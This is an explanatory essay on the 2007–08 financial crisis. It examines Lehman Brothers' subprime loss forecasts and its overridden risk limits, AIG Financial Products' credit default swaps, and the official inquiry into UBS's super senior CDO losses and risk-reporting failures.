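In August 2005, Lehman Brothers analysts published the following forecasts for a pool of new subprime mortgages. Losses are expressed as a share of the amount originally lent.

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% throughout | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% throughout | 15% | 3.2% |
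| Base | Slowing to +5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

Lehman's analysts made a good forecast of what a meltdown in house prices would do to these mortgages, but they gave such a fall only a 1 in 20 chance. Prices fell slightly faster than they had assumed, and by 2012 the expected loss on similar mortgage pools was about 22%.

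Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 6.0%, hardly more than in the base scenario, so the possibility of a meltdown had little effect on the pool's estimated value. The same weights imply that house prices would rise by about 5% a year for the next three years. Foote and colleagues considered even the base scenario optimistic, because American house prices had risen less than 1% a year faster than inflation from 1890 to 2004.

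But a 5% chance of a meltdown should still have worried anyone who held supposedly safe securities. According to Foote and colleagues, the meltdown would have caused massive losses on all but the highest-rated tranches, in many pools at once. A CDO built from BBB tranches would then have lost most of its value, including much of its super senior tranche. Taken literally, Lehman's table therefore implied about a 1 in 20 chance of ruin for these "super safe" holdings. Gerardi and colleagues found no report from 2005 or 2006 in which an analyst connected all of these steps.

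Lehman's analysts had named the bad scenario and calculated the losses, which counts against the theory that people neglected the risk because the scenario never came to mind. The theory could still be true of the executives who decided what the bank would hold, because they may not have read the table in the analysts' research report or connected it with the bank's CDOs.

Gerardi and colleagues also asked whether analysts in 2005 had enough data to predict the damage from a fall in prices. They split the growth in foreclosures into two factors, how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices and how much prices change:

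df/dt = (df/dp) × (dp/dt),

where f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. To test the first factor, they fitted a standard statistical model to Massachusetts homeowners from 2000 to 2004, almost none of whom owed more than their homes were worth. They then supplied the model with the prices that actually followed. It accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who had bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63% among those who had bought in 2005.

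The lack of data on falling prices is therefore a weaker excuse than it sounds. But Nicholas Souleles, who also commented on the paper, pointed out that analysts could not have known in advance which mathematical form of the model would work outside the range of their data. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledged that an analyst could have stayed optimistic by choosing the form that predicted the fewest defaults. Similarly ambiguous evidence also let the Berlin investors become more optimistic when somebody else bore most of their losses.

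Löffler (2008) examined the other factor, the fall in house prices. He applied standard forecasting methods to prices from 2005 or earlier and found that they produced stress scenarios worse than the fall that had followed. Banks claimed to plan for events as unlikely as these scenarios. He concluded that risk managers had either not used their tools or been overruled by senior managers. However, he was writing in December 2008, before house prices had finished falling.

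Many analysts resisted the idea that house prices could fall nationwide. In December 2005, analysts at one of the banks that Gerardi and colleagues studied called the risk "remote" because prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. Analysts at another bank had already answered this argument by noting that prices had fallen many times after adjusting for inflation. J.P. Morgan's analysts reported "early stabilization signs" in December 2006 and, after almost a year of bad news, still thought prices were near the bottom in September 2007. Their next update in the series, that November, began with the word "UGLY!" They had not been alone in expecting a recovery.

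### Were beliefs or incentives to blame?

Foote and colleagues argue that bad decisions before the crisis followed logically from mistaken beliefs about house prices. If a lender believes prices will rise quickly, it makes sense to lend to people who cannot prove their income, because a borrower in trouble can sell the house and repay the loan. The same belief makes a mortgage-backed security look safe to the bank that arranges it and to the investor who buys it.

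Issuers gave investors detailed data on the loans and clearly labelled those with unverified incomes, which counts against the popular story that bankers knowingly sold bad loans to ignorant investors. Investors also knew that lenders might be careless with loans they planned to sell. If investors had suspected that sellers were hiding the quality of their loans, they should have offered less or stopped buying, and the market should have shrunk. Instead, they bought more.

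Insiders lost heavily and an outsider gained the most, which is also evidence against the theory that insiders cheated outsiders. By June 2008, Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgages, UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. The biggest winner was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no background in mortgages, who made $15 billion by betting against subprime securities. His main insight, which he could work out from public data, was that house prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their long-term trend.

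Foote and colleagues used such figures to question a reform that American legislators adopted after the crisis, which requires lenders to keep 5% of the risk on certain mortgages. Lenders made $791 billion of subprime loans in 2006 and 2007. If they had kept 5%, or about $40 billion, and lost 35% of it, the whole industry would have lost $14 billion on the retained share. In the crisis, eight firms each lost more than that. If firms with so much at stake still misjudged the danger, a rule giving them a smaller stake would probably not have made them more careful.

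This argument is convincing about firms but less so about their managers, who could keep years of bonuses from a position that later cost the bank billions. The banks' losses are evidence against a plan to unload bad securities on customers, but they do not show that managers would have made the same choices with their own money.

Lucas also doubted that the analysts' reports showed what anyone believed. Banks use research reports to help sell securities, and forecasting a high probability of a housing crash would have amounted to advice to sell. After the crash, banks that admitted they had seen it coming would have risked lawsuits. Lucas thought the evidence pointed more towards deliberate risk-taking. By 2004 the extra interest that investors demanded on risky corporate debt had fallen to less than half its historical average. Because the amount of such debt was growing quickly, she took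 this as a sign that investors were willing to accept more risk, rather than that they expected few defaults. Her evidence is indirect, since it comes mainly from corporate debt, but it does not rely on what the banks said.

Foote and colleagues also could not explain why mortgage analysts and CDO analysts at the same firm had failed to notice that their conclusions clashed, a question they thought was central to why the crisis occurred. UBS, for example, held CDOs even though its own mortgage analysts' forecasts implied that a modest fall in house prices would make them nearly worthless. Foote and colleagues suggested that employees who saw the danger may have had no incentive to speak up, or may have been ignored. This brings incentives back into the explanation, but between departments of a bank instead of between the bank and its customers.

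Pay may have influenced even sincere beliefs. The Indian loan officers rated the same applications as safer when they earned a bonus for volume, and some may have believed their ratings. Foote and colleagues treat distorted beliefs and distorted incentives as competing explanations, but the incentives may have helped produce the beliefs.

Lehman's table shows that some people in the industry had considered a fall in prices and could estimate the damage. It does not establish that the people who wrote it believed the chance was 5%, because a cynical salesman might have written the same number as an honest optimist. The crash does not prove that the number was unreasonable either, since an event with a 5% chance happens one time in twenty. A forecast is better evidence of belief when the forecaster's own firm relies on it and will lose money if it is wrong.

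### AIG Financial Products

AIG relied on its forecasts in this way when its subsidiary AIG Financial Products promised to cover losses on super senior tranches, through contracts called credit default swaps. By the end of 2007, the subsidiary had sold protection on $78 billion of CDOs containing several kinds of debt, much of it tied to property, according to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014). The finance professor Gary Gorton had designed the model the subsidiary used to judge these deals.

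Andrew Forster, an executive at the subsidiary, described the model in *Testimony of Andrew Forster Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010). It started with the agencies' ratings of the bonds inside a CDO. The staff lowered some of these ratings, assumed that investors would recover little from bonds that defaulted, and used default rates worse than those of any recession since the Second World War. They then calculated how large the lower tranches had to be to absorb the losses, and added a cushion. McDonald and Paulson report that AIG aimed to be 99.85% confident of no losses in a scenario centred on the worst post-war recession. The model still relied on ratings, and lowering a few of them would not necessarily correct for bonds that were all likely to fail together.

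The model also measured only the risk of default, but AIG could run short of cash without any defaults. Many of its contracts let the buyer demand collateral (cash or securities held as a guarantee of payment) if the market value of the insured tranche fell. Suppose AIG had insured a $1 billion tranche that would eventually pay in full, so the model would have put the loss at zero. If the tranche's price fell to 70 cents on the dollar, the buyer might still demand $300 million at once. AIG would get this back if the price recovered, but would need to find the money in the meantime. According to an account reprinted in Crossing Wall Street's *The Fall of AIG*, AIG knew the model did not measure the risk of collateral demands or write-downs.

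Some of the staff saw that the mortgage market was getting worse. Forster began asking questions in the summer of 2005, including whether the model needed further analysis of deals with many low credit scores or a concentration of loans in one region. He and his colleagues worried that lending standards were falling, and by early 2006 they had decided to stop insuring new CDOs with subprime loans. Gorton told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it seemed "kind of odd" when the CDO business carried on without them. But they kept the contracts they had already sold and did not hedge them by paying for a position that would gain if the tranches lost value. Forster explained that they thought the risk was too remote, and that hedging would have contradicted the analysis the business was based on.

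Forster's colleagues could have bought some protection cheaply. Gerardi and colleagues found that the cost of insuring BBB-rated subprime securities did not rise during 2006. Executives who secretly expected heavy defaults and cared about AIG's survival should have bought it. Forster's colleagues did not, which suggests that they believed the model, although hedging would also have reduced the profits the unit could report.

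Buyers began demanding collateral around July 2007. In August, Joseph Cassano, who ran the subsidiary, told investors it was hard to imagine a scenario "within any kind of realm of reason that would see us losing $1" on the swaps. That same month, according to ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral*, Goldman Sachs demanded $1.5 billion in collateral and AIG privately agreed to post $450 million. Cassano may have meant that the tranches would not default, which is what the model assessed. Even so, investors would have learned little from his remark about the cash demands AIG already faced.

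Cassano's conduct that autumn makes the remark harder to interpret. Joseph St. Denis, the subsidiary's vice president for accounting policy, resigned after Cassano said he had excluded him from valuing the swaps for fear that St. Denis would "pollute the process". Cassano may have been protecting a sincere belief, or hiding losses he suspected. In December he told investors that the estimated unrealised loss was $1.5 billion. According to the *AIG Statement Summary* (2010), one of the calculations behind this figure included adjustments of $3.6 billion and $732 million.

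By the time of the government rescue on 16 September 2008, AIG had lost more than $33.9 billion on these swaps and handed over $22.4 billion in collateral. In a separate business, it had lent out its insurers' bonds for cash and also lost heavily on the mortgage securities it bought with that cash. The Lowy Institute noted that in 2010 Cassano still maintained there would have been few, if any, realised losses on the swaps. He had a reputation to defend by then, so his consistency is only modest evidence that he was sincere.

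McDonald and Paulson tested the claim that AIG's property-related holdings would have paid in full. By September 2014, the assets that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had taken over from AIG's swaps and bond-lending business had been permanently written down by almost 4%, and further write-downs were likely. Cassano was therefore wrong about defaults. But most of the write-downs came after the New York Fed had sold the assets, long after the demands for collateral began in 2007 and AIG ran out of cash.

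## The inquiry into UBS

UBS, the Swiss bank that underwrote the Kleros CDO, lost more in the crisis than any other European bank, as UBS (2010) later acknowledged to its shareholders. Its leaders did not learn how much the bank had at stake in American mortgages until August 2007. The Swiss bank regulator, the Federal Banking Commission, began investigating why in January 2008, and first made UBS examine itself using a detailed questionnaire. UBS delivered its answers on 4 April and published a summary for shareholders two weeks later. The regulator then made its own inquiries and talked to the people responsible. It published its conclusions in a summary, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), which agreed with UBS on every important point.

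UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. About half of that, $21.7 billion, came from super senior CDOs, which its staff had considered almost free of risk. UBS held roughly $50 billion of them just before the crisis, so it wrote off about 43% of the holding. The other half came from securities backed by mortgages and other American debts. Some of these belonged to Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house hedge fund that UBS announced in 2005 and closed in May 2007. The fund's strategies accounted for about 22% of all the write-downs.

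### Ambition, caution and cheap money

UBS had announced that it meant to make its investment bank a market leader. It lagged behind its rivals in fixed income (trading bonds and other debt), and many of its specialists had left for Dillon Read. Lukas Hässig, writing in The Sunday Telegraph (2008), reported that consultants had recommended CDOs as a way to close the gap. The OECD's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (2009), which condenses UBS's shareholder report, describes how the executive board approved a growth plan in March 2006. The board stressed that staff must carefully analyse and tightly control any hard-to-sell positions that resulted. It made no specific decision to increase the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages.

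UBS acted on this caution. It repeatedly refused its investment bankers' requests for higher risk limits and turned down some of their deals to finance heavily indebted companies. After losing a lot of money on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, it also strictly preferred securities it could sell to loans it might have to keep. AAA-rated mortgage securities seemed to suit both the bank's ambition and its caution, because a desk could buy them in bulk without appearing to take much risk.

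Even the liquidity reserve, which UBS kept so that it could raise cash quickly, was partly invested in such securities. In *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, Varma highlighted the shareholder report's explanation. Around the end of 2002, UBS's credit risk controllers downgraded Japan, so the unit that ran the reserve had to cut its Japanese holdings and started buying American asset-backed securities. The unit assumed it could sell these within a month at an acceptable price. UBS later wrote $1.99 billion off the reserve.

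UBS could borrow cheaply because of its strong credit rating, and it passed the money on to all its trading desks on the same terms, whatever they bought. The OECD put the margin that traders earned over this cost at only 0.2 percentage points. At that margin, $50 billion of super senior tranches would bring in $100 million a year, and the $21.7 billion write-down would equal 217 years of that income. A desk needs an enormous holding to make a worthwhile profit on such a thin margin, and UBS had no firm limit on its balance sheet to prevent this. Senior managers had discussed a limit since 2005, but a group risk committee was still rejecting the idea in March 2007.

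The CDO desk also earned fees for arranging deals. Labour and Capital's *UBS and the pay problem* (2008) reprinted the rates from the pay section of UBS's shareholder report. The desk charged about 1.25% to 1.5% for mezzanine CDOs, which bankers built from lower-rated tranches, and 0.3% to 0.5% for "high-grade" ones. On a $1 billion deal, the fee would be at least $12.5 million for a mezzanine CDO and at most $5 million for a high-grade one. To complete the deals, UBS kept up to 60% of the CDOs on its own books.

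### How the holdings dropped out of the risk reports

UBS's risk controllers accepted the AAA rating of super senior tranches without question and treated the tranches like AAA-rated corporate or government bonds. The bank's risk systems lacked most of the information that might have made the controllers doubt the rating, such as the year lenders made the underlying loans.

The controllers then relied on the rating to calculate value at risk (VaR). They viewed the tranches as "VaR neutral", meaning that buying more of them added nothing to the estimate, so the tranches did not show up in key risk reports. A limit on the face value of such holdings would have caught the exposure that the model missed, but most business lines had none. The Sunday Telegraph described a sign of the same weakness from 2004, when UBS added more historical data on mortgage securities to its model and its value at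 risk fell. UBS attributed the fall partly to its growing volume of highly rated securities, so it was reporting less risk while its exposure was increasing.

UBS had also bought protection on many of the tranches, and its reports to senior managers left out positions that staff considered hedged. Some of these hedges covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of a portfolio's value. Suppose UBS held $1 billion of tranches with protection against losses of up to 4%. Senior managers would have seen an exposure of zero. If the tranches then lost 40% of their value, the protection would pay $40 million and UBS would lose the other $360 million.

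Other hedges were contracts with specialist bond insurers. An insurer that covers many CDOs will be in financial trouble whenever CDOs lose value, which is when its customers need it to pay. UBS relied mainly on its internal ratings of the insurers and did not allow for this risk.

UBS did not hedge the mortgage securities it was collecting for a future CDO, but it bought a hedge when it completed the CDO and kept the top tranche. The managers in charge of the CDO desk therefore thought that each finished deal reduced the bank's risk. In August 2007 UBS had CHF 173.8 billion of positions that would lose money if the American mortgage market fell, and CHF 66.1 billion of positions that would gain. Senior managers had received no concise overview of the total until the crisis.

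Stress tests, the executive board's main tool for managing risk, could have revealed the problem, but UBS based them on historical statistics and discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that the bank's governing bodies had not challenged the scenarios enough.

A severe scenario alone would not have been enough. In 2002, according to The Sunday Telegraph, UBS tested how a 20% to 30% fall in American property prices would affect about $25 billion of positions. The predicted loss was $500 million, or 2%, which puzzled the bank's specialists. UBS held different securities by 2007, but the 2002 result resembles that of Standard & Poor's stress test in 2005.

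Lehman's executives had to overrule models that showed the danger, but UBS's executives could build up a ruinous position while trusting theirs. UBS's internal reports were still favourable until mid-2007. At the end of May, its fixed income managers drafted a paper that forecast considerable growth in securitisation and proposed substantially higher value-at-risk limits. They added more super senior tranches that quarter, although some competitors had begun cutting back in the third quarter of 2006.

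### Warnings inside the bank

Several groups at UBS had noticed part of the problem. Its fixed income research analysts published regular reports on the worsening subprime market and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" From the beginning of 2007, they asked whether models could value subprime securities properly, or whether only market indexes could give an accurate price. The trading side did not respond. But the analysts never gave the most important warning, that AAA-rated securities would suffer, because they did not expect this to happen. Foote and colleagues found that it followed from UBS's own mortgage forecasts.

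After Dillon Read lost money on subprime securities, UBS's internal auditors analysed the losses for a group risk committee and mentioned that the layers protecting a AAA-rated CDO could erode suddenly. The committee asked for a "Deep Dive" into the investment bank's positions to see whether it was running similar risks, but received the results only after the crisis had begun. In late July, senior managers at the investment bank grasped how serious the problem was. The chairman and the chief executive first saw a full picture on 6 August.

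The bank's risk controllers were poorly placed to intervene. Traders found the controllers' checks tedious and obstructive, and pressed every day for quick approval. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought that controllers had tended to respond by checking as quickly and as little as possible. Staff also approved CDO deals one at a time and late in the process. When a deal involved one of the thin portfolio hedges, the approval process began only after UBS had the super senior tranches on its books.

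Hässig's reporting suggests that controllers may also have been afraid. In 2002 risk managers from Zurich visited the American trading desks and estimated that it would take six months to a year to sell the desks' property-related positions. They later advised UBS not to let these positions grow. According to The Sunday Telegraph, the head of market risk responded by recommending that they look for work elsewhere. UBS replied to the newspaper that its losses came from securities based on mortgages issued in 2006 and 2007, when lenders had lowered their standards too far. That is a fair defence of the 2002 positions. But if the incident happened as Hässig described it, other controllers would have learned that they might lose their jobs for giving a warning.

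### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had consciously taken incalculable risks solely to obtain higher bonuses. It also did not find that risk controllers had recognised the danger and deliberately ignored it. It cited the optimistic internal reports and the continued purchases in the second quarter of 2007, which would make little sense if those involved had expected a collapse and cared about the bank. The historian Tobias Straumann, whom UBS commissioned to study its failures, reached a similar conclusion in 2010. According to WealthBriefing's *UBS Cites Cultural Failings, Complacent Management In Probing New Report*, he found complacent managers who wrongly thought everything was under control, and no sign that they were gamblers.

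The purchases are better evidence of senior managers' beliefs than of traders'. UBS often recorded the profit on a transaction on its first day, so a trader's bonus did not directly depend on how the position performed later. The bank measured bonuses against gross revenue after personnel costs and did not formally account for whether the earnings would last. Even a trader who expected a crash could therefore have gained by buying more in the spring of 2007. Senior staff received a larger share of their pay in deferred equity and had more to lose.

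Euromoney's *There's only one lesson to learn from UBS* argued that pay was the central problem, although UBS had left it to the last page of its shareholder report. UBS did not assess how much each cause had contributed, so its findings neither confirm nor refute this. They are compatible with the conclusion of the regulator, who ruled out only that managers knowingly took the risks solely for their bonuses. Bonuses could still have been one motive among several, or have made people slow to question a AAA rating, much as pay based on volume may have swayed the Indian loan officers. UBS found no special pay arrangements for the staff who held subprime positions, so any such influence came from its ordinary bonus system.

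The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008) had a reason to prefer an innocent explanation. It had supervised UBS during the boom, and it admitted that supervisors had also failed to recognise the danger in time. When it said that "no one could have foreseen the practical implications" of the crisis, it excused its own work as well as the bank's. That statement is also hard to reconcile with its observation that some competitors had started to reduce their exposure in 2006. The commission announced its findings on 16 October 2008, the day UBS agreed to a state rescue. The government provided CHF 6 billion of capital, and the central bank agreed to take over up to $60 billion of UBS's securities.

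UBS had its own interests to protect. Its general counsel and internal auditors had prepared the original inquiry with help from outside law firms, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. They had not set out to establish whether individual managers were responsible. In 2010 UBS said it would not sue its former leaders, partly because doing so would significantly weaken its position in pending lawsuits. An inquiry that found deliberate wrongdoing could also have weakened that position.

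The regulator called the failure to assess and limit the super senior holdings "a grave omission" and ruled that UBS had breached its legal duty of proper business conduct. But it took no action against the bank's current leaders, and its practice was not to judge the fitness of those who had already left. The former chief executive, the former head of the investment bank and the former chief financial officer together received 33 million francs for 2007, according to InvestmentNews' *UBS chairman takes 90% pay cut*. The regulator called some of the severance payments to departing investment bankers "irritating", but accepted that UBS owed them under its contracts.

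The strongest reason to doubt that UBS simply overlooked the danger is that it had considered harsher stress assumptions and judged them unrealistic. Accepting them would have made a profitable business look dangerous. The theory of neglected risk would fit better if nobody at UBS had thought of a severe crash. The regulator did not publish who made the judgment or on what grounds. It may have been an honest conclusion from years of calm prices, or a motivated belief.

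## Inquiries into Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and HBOS: risk managers overruled

Unlike UBS's leaders, executives at Lehman Brothers had daily reports showing that the firm was over its own risk limit, and they raised the limit. The fullest account is the *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), by the lawyer whom the bankruptcy court appointed to examine the failure. His team interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed about 35 million pages of documents.

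Executives who dislike a risk manager's advice can remove the manager, decide without consulting them, or hear them out and overrule them. Lehman's leaders did all three to people who objected. Executives who overrule a warning cannot later claim they were unaware of the danger. Those who don't consult their risk managers may never learn how large the danger is, and may prefer not to. Removing a risk manager also teaches those who remain that they could lose their positions for giving a warning.

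### The limit that kept rising

Lehman had mostly bought assets such as mortgages to package and resell, a practice its staff called "the moving business". In 2006 the chief executive, Richard Fuld, and his closest colleagues decided to go into "the storage business" and keep more assets as investments. They chose commercial property, stakes in private companies, and leveraged loans, which mainly financed takeovers. They planned for revenue to grow by 13% a year, and for the balance sheet and the firm's "risk appetite" to grow by 15%.

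Lehman Brothers' *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005), a set of slides for its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), defined risk appetite as the amount of revenue the firm was "prepared to lose" in a year. The slides specified 95% confidence, so a limit of $3.3 billion meant roughly that Lehman accepted a 1 in 20 chance of losing more than that. Staff calculated daily how much of the limit the firm was using.

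Lehman told the SEC in writing that the firm-wide limit was a "binding constraint" that "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". Inside the firm, most people thought that senior managers could deal with a breach by allowing a temporary exception or by raising the limit. They raised it three times in little more than a year:

| When | Firm-wide limit | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2006 | $2.3 billion | Starting point |
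| End of 2006 | $3.3 billion | The chief risk officer had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion |
| September 2007 | $3.5 billion | A huge property deal had just entered the risk figures |
| January 2008 | $4.0 billion | Risk had peaked at almost 22% over the previous limit |

Managers backdated the last increase to 3 December 2007, which erased any breaches after that date.

The limit was a poor check on optimism because Lehman's calculation started from the revenue that executives expected, on the reasoning that a firm that expects to earn more can afford to lose more. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a firm expects revenue of $20 billion, has costs of $15 billion and wants a profit of at least $2.5 billion, so it can afford to lose $2.5 billion. If its executives raise their revenue forecast by 5%, to $21 billion, the limit rises by 40%, to $3.5 billion.

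Lehman assumed revenue of $21 billion for 2008, 9% more than in 2007, although credit markets were already in trouble. Outside analysts expected about $19.2 billion. Lehman's officers also changed other parts of the risk limit calculation. Valukas's financial advisers worked out that the previous year's assumptions would have produced a limit of about $2.5 billion instead of $4.0 billion.

### Archstone: risk managers bypassed

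In May 2007 Lehman committed to its largest single investment when it and the property company Tishman Speyer agreed to buy Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 American apartments, for about $22 billion. Lehman promised $8.5 billion in loans, a permanent stake of $250 million and about $2.3 billion of "bridge equity", an ownership stake it meant to resell within months. It forecast more than $1.3 billion of income from the deal over ten years.

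Senior executives on two committees considered the deal repeatedly and made the head of the property business find a partner to share the cost. But the firm's risk managers told Valukas that they had had very little say. Nobody calculated in advance how much risk the purchase would add, although it was obviously large enough to break the limit.

Lehman normally counted a deal in its risk figures as soon as it committed to the deal. An internal note shows that Lehman did not add Archstone to its risk system until 13 August, more than two months late. The delay may have been innocent, because risk managers were struggling to calculate a stable figure for the bridge equity. The chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, said she "hit the roof" when she learned of it. The daily reports for June and July showed Lehman close to its limit when it was probably well over.

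By the time the deal closed in October, Lehman and its partners had sold only $71 million of their combined $4.6 billion of bridge equity.

Lehman's executives told the board about the breaches late and understated them. On 11 September they told a board committee that the firm was within its limit, which they had raised four days earlier. This was true of the monthly average for August, but by the day of the meeting Lehman was over the new limit too, by $97 million. On 15 October the chief financial officer, Christopher O'Meara, told the full board about a breach and gave the previous month's average, which was $200 million over the limit. Lehman was $769 million over that day. O'Meara had also ordered staff to remove the limit from the chart that usually showed it to directors beside the firm's risk. He told Valukas that the breach did not trouble management and that he preferred to explain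 it in person.

Better information might have made little difference to the directors' decisions. They had all supported the growth strategy and agreed that Lehman needed to take more risk to compete. Several would have liked to know how long the breaches had lasted and to discuss them with management, but none said that knowing would have changed their minds.

### Thirty loans: risk managers heard and overruled

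Lehman also capped the size of individual leveraged loans and the amount it could lose on each one. Because Lehman had less equity than its competitors, its cap was lower, and it had to refuse some large deals or take a smaller part in them. In late 2006 its executives decided to stop enforcing the cap.

Antoncic wanted to keep the $250 million cap on losses, partly because the terms of these loans were getting worse for lenders. Alex Kirk also wanted to keep it. He ran the business that made the loans, so his objection is harder to dismiss as a risk manager's habitual caution. Fuld, his deputy Joseph Gregory and the head of investment banking, Hugh McGee, overruled them. By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded the cap, some by a factor of six. On 24 of its largest deals, it had promised roughly $10 billion more than the cap would have allowed.

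The executives who overruled Antoncic and Kirk knew the loans were risky for what they paid. They thought each dollar earned on a loan would bring in five dollars of later business from the same clients. That expectation could justify accepting the risk of any one loan, but it is a less convincing reason for making all of them at once, since one bad year in the credit markets could hurt them all. Antoncic made this point to Steven Berkenfeld, who chaired the committee that approved the loans. When he said he liked all of the deals under consideration, she answered that he could like one or another, but not all of them together.

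She turned out to be right within months. In July 2007, when some executives feared that Lehman could not fund all its commitments, its joint chief administrative officer, Ian Lowitt, wrote to O'Meara that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits".

### Stress tests that left out the property

Lehman also ran monthly stress tests using 13 or 14 scenarios, some based on past crises such as the 1987 stock market crash. When it introduced the tests in about 2005, it applied them only to assets it could readily trade. It left out commercial property and private companies, which made little difference while it owned few of them.

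Lehman kept the exclusion after 2006, while it was rapidly buying these assets. Its internal auditors advised that the tests should cover the main risks in its portfolio, including assets that would be hard to sell, but Lehman took no significant steps to do this until 2008. Until late 2007 it also left out leveraged loans that it had promised but not yet paid out, apparently by mistake.

In 2008 Lehman's risk staff finally ran stress tests that included assets its usual tests left out, such as property and private companies. In one scenario, property and private companies accounted for $7.4 billion of a $9.4 billion loss. In another, assets left out of the usual tests accounted for $10.9 billion of a $13.4 billion loss. The tests Lehman shared with the SEC had never shown a loss as high as $4 billion. Nobody showed the new results to Lehman's senior managers.

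Valukas (2010) told Congress, in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, that Lehman's models had calculated its risk accurately and that its leaders had chosen to ignore them. That is a fair description of how they treated the risk limits, because they knew they were taking more risk than they had said they would. But the stress tests left them without a regular estimate of what that risk could cost, and some of them may have believed that the worst case was a loss of $3 billion or $4 billion.

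### What happened to the people who objected

Lehman told outsiders that its risk managers were independent of the traders, but according to Valukas, its risk department reported to the head of a business line in 2006 and 2007, contrary to an SEC rule that it should report directly to senior management. In 2006 one executive, David Goldfarb, had a job title that covered both risk and "principal investing", which Lehman was trying to expand.

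Michael Gelband, who ran Lehman's fixed income division, thought many leveraged loans were too risky for what they earned. In May 2007 Lehman announced that he was leaving to pursue other interests, and told its staff that he had "philosophical differences" with Fuld and Gregory about growth. Valukas concluded that they had removed him for several reasons, including that he was not expanding the business aggressively enough, but Fuld gave a different account.

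Fuld had a reason to discount Gelband's objections, which he took for a quarrel over profits. Gelband's division had to carry the leveraged loans on its balance sheet but received credit for only half the income. The investment bankers received the other half and carried none of the risk. Fuld may have been partly right, but Gelband could have been protecting his division's profits and still have been correct about the risk.

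Fuld and Gregory replaced Gelband with Roger Nagioff, who lived in London and had no direct experience of fixed income. Nagioff almost immediately reached the same conclusion as Gelband. He found the leveraged loan business "gargantuan", and on 31 May he showed Fuld a calculation indicating that it could lose $3.2 billion in a crisis. Fuld was surprised and concerned, and let him pursue it. Four weeks later Fuld, Gregory and McGee authorised a plan to cut the outstanding commitments from about $36 billion to $20 billion by the end of the year.

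This episode suggests that Fuld would listen to some warnings, but it also shows how removing one critic can delay the next. Kirk, who helped Nagioff make the case, believed that Gelband had lost his job partly because he opposed the loans. Nagioff thought he would have only one chance to persuade Fuld, so he and Kirk moved carefully. Between Nagioff's conversation with Fuld and the halt to new loans in August, Lehman took on another $25.4 billion of commitments. Lehman was already negotiating some of these deals and did not think it could abruptly drop them.

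It is less clear why Lehman replaced Antoncic. Newspapers reported before the bankruptcy that the firm had removed her for opposing its risky investments. In September 2007 Lehman announced that O'Meara, the chief financial officer, would replace her in December. Valukas found no evidence that the change was related to the breaches of the limit or what the board heard about them in the preceding three or four months. Antoncic had lost arguments about the size of the limit and the cap on loans, but the surviving documents do not establish that she lost her job because of them. In October, before taking over from her, O'Meara took the limit off the board's chart.

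### The regulator knew

The SEC supervised Lehman through a programme that the big American investment banks had joined voluntarily to avoid supervision by the European Union. The SEC received monthly figures on Lehman's limits and how much risk the firm was taking. In October 2007 SEC staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over a limit it had just raised. They asked whether the right people inside Lehman knew, but did nothing else. They also knew that Lehman's stress tests left out commercial property.

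SEC officials told Valukas that they did not second-guess a firm's business decisions as long as its senior managers knew of any breach. On that view, the limit required Lehman's managers to think before they took more risk, but did not stop them from taking it. Yet Lehman had gained entry to the programme by describing the limit as one it could never exceed, and once the SEC accepted the breaches, nobody was left who would enforce it.

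In 2010 the officials involved gave Congress different explanations. Courthouse News reported that the SEC's new chairman, Mary Schapiro, conceded that the programme was "flawed in its design" and had never had enough staff, and that the SEC could have pushed its authority further. Her predecessor, Cox (2010), said that the usual supervisory measures had not given adequate early warning, so regulators developed tougher stress tests in 2008. Lehman failed several tests in May and June 2008, but neither the SEC nor the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told it to strengthen its finances. In *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers*, Bernanke (2010) pointed out that the Federal Reserve was not Lehman's supervisor.

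Cox's explanation does not fit the autumn of 2007 well, because the SEC then had a clear sign of trouble in Lehman's own monthly figures. A stricter regulator might still have failed to save Lehman. By October the firm already owned Archstone and had made most of its loans, and Valukas did not think any single government action would certainly have prevented the bankruptcy.

### What Lehman's leaders expected

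Valukas concluded that the decisions to exceed the limits were flawed but "made in the expectation of profit, not loss". He therefore found no grounds for suing Lehman's leaders over them. He had to apply the law of Delaware, where Lehman was incorporated, and courts there leave business decisions alone unless those decisions are reckless or irrational. His conclusion means that the executives' conduct was not reckless or irrational by that standard, but it does not show that their judgment was reasonable.

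Even a manager who knowingly risks ruining the bank expects a profit in most years, so an expectation of profit doesn't show what Lehman's leaders thought of the tail risk either. The strategy they gave for buying when others were selling is better evidence that their optimism was sincere. They thought that trouble in subprime mortgages would not spread to commercial property or the wider economy, and that Lehman could gain ground while its competitors retreated. Government regulators, who had no bonuses to protect, also underestimated how far the trouble would spread.

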